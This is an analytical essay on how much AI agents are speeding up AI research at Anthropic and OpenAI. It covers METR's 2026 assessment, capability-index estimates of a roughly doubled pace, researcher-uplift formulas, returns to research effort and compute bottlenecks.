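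Gains are much smaller on code that experts have already optimized. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best, had made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the piece had accounted for only about 5% of it. The saving was in real training, and 1% of a run that size is still a lot of computing. But AlphaEvolve is now old, so the 1% is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

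Anthropic has also tested its models on a whole research project, about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

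Anthropic tested models' research judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher took a detour. Each model was given the session up to that point and prompted for a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment in a researcher's day resembled one set or the other, the researcher would have to be on a detour more than two thirds of the time for the judge to prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more often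 than not. The test is better evidence of improvement between models, though the judge is also Claude and might favor the way Claude models write.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed a broader measure. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

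In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person.

These figures measure who does the work, not how much gets done. If the 26% now took people no time and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The collaborative work is probably faster too, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

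### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI published its first report, *Research acceleration*, on September 6, 2026. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, including agents that run in parallel. Six hours of agent work add the same amount to this figure whether or not the agent succeeds.

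OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on November 18. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August.

OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments each in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its compute had grown a lot over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase. There are also smaller signs that agents save some work. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had broken.

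The second report's main measure of results is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. The Rundown AI reports these success rates without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed between March and October. Such changes can raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve, because agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they moved to 70% checks and 30% inference code, it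 would rise to about 63%. OpenAI's rates at least doubled, and it would take a very large change in the mix of tasks to explain that, but some of the increase may have come from people learning what to delegate.

One might expect an agent with METR's 27-hour horizon to do far better than this on tasks of a few hours. Naam also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can do with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's trend.

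OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative is no agents, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, a factor of 1.67. Greenblatt points out that adding people helps much less than making the same people faster, because a larger team can't divide up work that has to happen in sequence. Making each researcher faster by a factor of less than 1.67 would therefore be as valuable as having 1.67 times as many researchers. The survey result is still opinion, but it is much closer to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 than to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll.

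Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote.

OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. Compute is another limit, and may matter more as the others ease. The "outputs" in the November report include code, experiments and a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index comes closest of these to measuring the pace of progress, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*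 (2026) relied on Anthropic's version of it.

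## Whether a whole lab is moving faster, and what that says about returns to research

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

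Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR writes that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The main evidence that remains public is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

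### How the index gives a figure of 1.9

Epoch AI designed the original index to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. In simplified form, it assumes that each model's score on each benchmark follows a curve:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The index uses the values that best fit all the scores together, and $C_m$ is the model's place on it.

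Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimates that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That would be about 26 points a year on the old scale. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as finding as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

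The earlier public models alone were consistent with progress having jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, about five months ahead of schedule, but Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. METR added the unreleased models, dating each by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models rule out a single jump. Brinsa (2026) writes more cautiously in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they make a lasting change look more plausible.

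The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most fit the data about equally well. Much of that range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among tasks. On the logistic curve above, for example, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes 3.7 times as much added ability as going from 50% to 55%, but on a similar curve based on the normal distribution, it takes 2.9 times as much. The newest models are the ones near the top of many benchmarks, so the choice of curve affects how fast recent progress looks.

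The results also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI prepared the data for its own acceleration tests in four ways, such as keeping only models that beat every earlier one or only the main releases of three companies. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. It gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress.

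### How much of it is due to AI

After reviewing Anthropic's internal compute data, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already adding compute before October 2025, so compute could explain a faster pace only if compute growth had also sped up. This rules out one obvious alternative explanation, but several others remain.

One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more. A better training method could also improve several successive models. If AI had helped find or test that method, it would be hard to say how much of the gain to credit to AI.

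An unusually slow stretch before late 2025 would also make the later rise look larger, as would training that improves benchmark scores more than it improves real work. Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up, but that evidence has much the same weakness because it comes mostly from well-specified tasks.

METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in the late-2025 speedup, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. If it is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

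### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace, defined as two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the baseline must be at least as fast as the best sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. The threshold also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

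In April, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the company's pace. By August, its public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

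METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't yet. The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low.

On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on internal research as "in line with current trends". The effect could still be a large speed-up if the trend had become steeper.

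On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It didn't say which models, or how much acceleration it expects from them. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations because by the time a new model's benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it had happened, so its April statement may have understated the acceleration even at the time.

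### How much faster researchers would have to be

Greenblatt's estimate that doubling the pace takes a researcher uplift of about 5.3 rests on this rule from Redwood Research for the speed of algorithmic research:

$$S = U^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here $U$ is researcher uplift and $C$ is the factor by which compute for experiments has increased. If $C$ stays at 1, an uplift of about 3.5 doubles $S$. The overall pace doubles only when $S$ reaches 2.5, because part of the progress comes from bigger training runs.

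In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reaches a higher number in three steps. First, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Second, Cotra assumes that researchers and experiment compute matter equally, so the uplift has to be the square of that number, or 4 to 9. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes more uplift than reaching it did. Cotra's guess for today is about 10.

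The first two steps hardly differ from Greenblatt's. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, squaring gives 6.25 instead of 5.3. Most of the gap comes from the third step, because Greenblatt's rule describes progress at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns by design.

The weight given to researchers matters much more. This table uses Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms provide two thirds of progress, and supposes that AI caused the whole acceleration:

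| Overall pace | Uplift needed, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 times | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.9 times | 3.4 | 4.7 | 17 |
| 3 times | 7.2 | 12 | 102 |

The 2.83 uplift from Kwa (2026) implies a pace of about 1.5, which is closer to the estimate with all developers' models than to the main estimate. But Kwa's figure covers only coding agents in the second quarter, and the models have improved since.

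Cotra finds support for an uplift of 10 in informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Earlier surveys give good reason to think the staff overestimated their speedup. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, an uplift of 4 or 5 would be enough for METR's main estimate, so the poll result doesn't have to be accurate.

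### When progress would keep accelerating

Whether progress could keep accelerating on fixed compute depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much a lab gets out of each unit of compute, $Q$ all the research effort so far, and $E$ the effort being added per year. Then:

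$$A \propto Q^{r}, \qquad \text{growth rate of } A = r\,\frac{E}{Q} \propto E\,A^{-1/r}$$

The factor $A^{-1/r}$ shrinks as software improves, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$:

$$\text{growth rate of } A \propto A^{\,1-1/r}$$

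If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, five doublings take 24 months. With $r = 0.8$, software still improves, but each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and five take 44 months.

The published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), from Epoch AI, found about 0.8 for computer chess, where the data are relatively good, and about 1.4 for computer vision, where the estimate is much less certain. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That central estimate is only slightly above 1, so modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

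### Whether faster researchers can make up for scarce compute

The calculation above assumes that research needs only more AI researchers. If it also needs compute for experiments, and that compute is fixed, then under Greenblatt's exponent, doubling the number and speed of AI researchers multiplies effective research effort by only $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46. Progress then accelerates only if $r$ is above $1/0.55$, or about 1.8. This condition is much harder to meet, at least if $r$ measures the returns to researchers and compute growing together.

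Compute could be an even tighter limit if it is hard to replace. Take a formula in which researchers and compute have equal weight but substitute poorly for each other (an elasticity of 0.5):

$$S = \frac{1}{\,0.5/U + 0.5/C\,}$$

With $C = 1$, an uplift of 2 gives $S = 1.33$ and an uplift of 10 gives $S = 1.82$, but $S$ stays below 2 however large the uplift is. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, overall progress could be at most 1.67 times as fast. METR's main estimate, with 80% of the increase due to AI, is above that limit, so it counts against this version of the bottleneck. An acceleration of 1.4 would be well below the limit.

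In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate directly how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two replace each other easily. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments grow along with the largest AI systems, the two are complements, so more of one is little use without more of the other. Data from four companies over a decade isn't enough to choose between the models with confidence.

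The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can rely on small experiments. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips, and that better researchers would learn more from each. The counterargument is that a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If every important idea needs a test near full scale, faster researchers will mostly wait for results.

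### Why one speed-up doesn't reveal r

A single boost to research effort can double the pace of progress for a while, whatever the value of $r$. A doubled pace therefore doesn't by itself show that acceleration is compounding, although some people read it that way. Cotra writes that if acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Suppose a lab's cumulative effort has been doubling every year, and AI then makes the effort it adds each year three times what it would have been without AI. Set the effort so far at 1. Without AI, the lab would have added 1 over the next year and reached 2, which is one doubling. With AI, it adds 3 and reaches 4, which is two doublings, so it makes two years of progress in one. The year after, it adds 6 instead of the 2 it would have added without AI and reaches 10, which is only 1.3 doublings. In the third year it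 makes just 1.1 years of progress, and the pace soon returns to normal.

These ratios are the same for $r = 0.5$ and $r = 2$, because $r$ multiplies the old and new paces equally. To keep the pace doubled, the lab's effort would have to quadruple every year instead of doubling, so AI's contribution would have to double every year, which is Cotra's point about ideas getting harder to find. A pace that stayed doubled for several years would therefore show that AI's contribution was growing. To estimate $r$, one would also need to know how much effort and compute went into each improvement.

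*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This makes an immediate slowdown less likely, though Anthropic redacted the details that would let others judge the finding. METR also reports that AI on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, so people still do work that the fully automated version of the equation assumes AI has taken over. Anthropic is also still adding compute, and a lab with more chips every year could keep accelerating without ever reaching the limit it would hit if its compute stopped growing.
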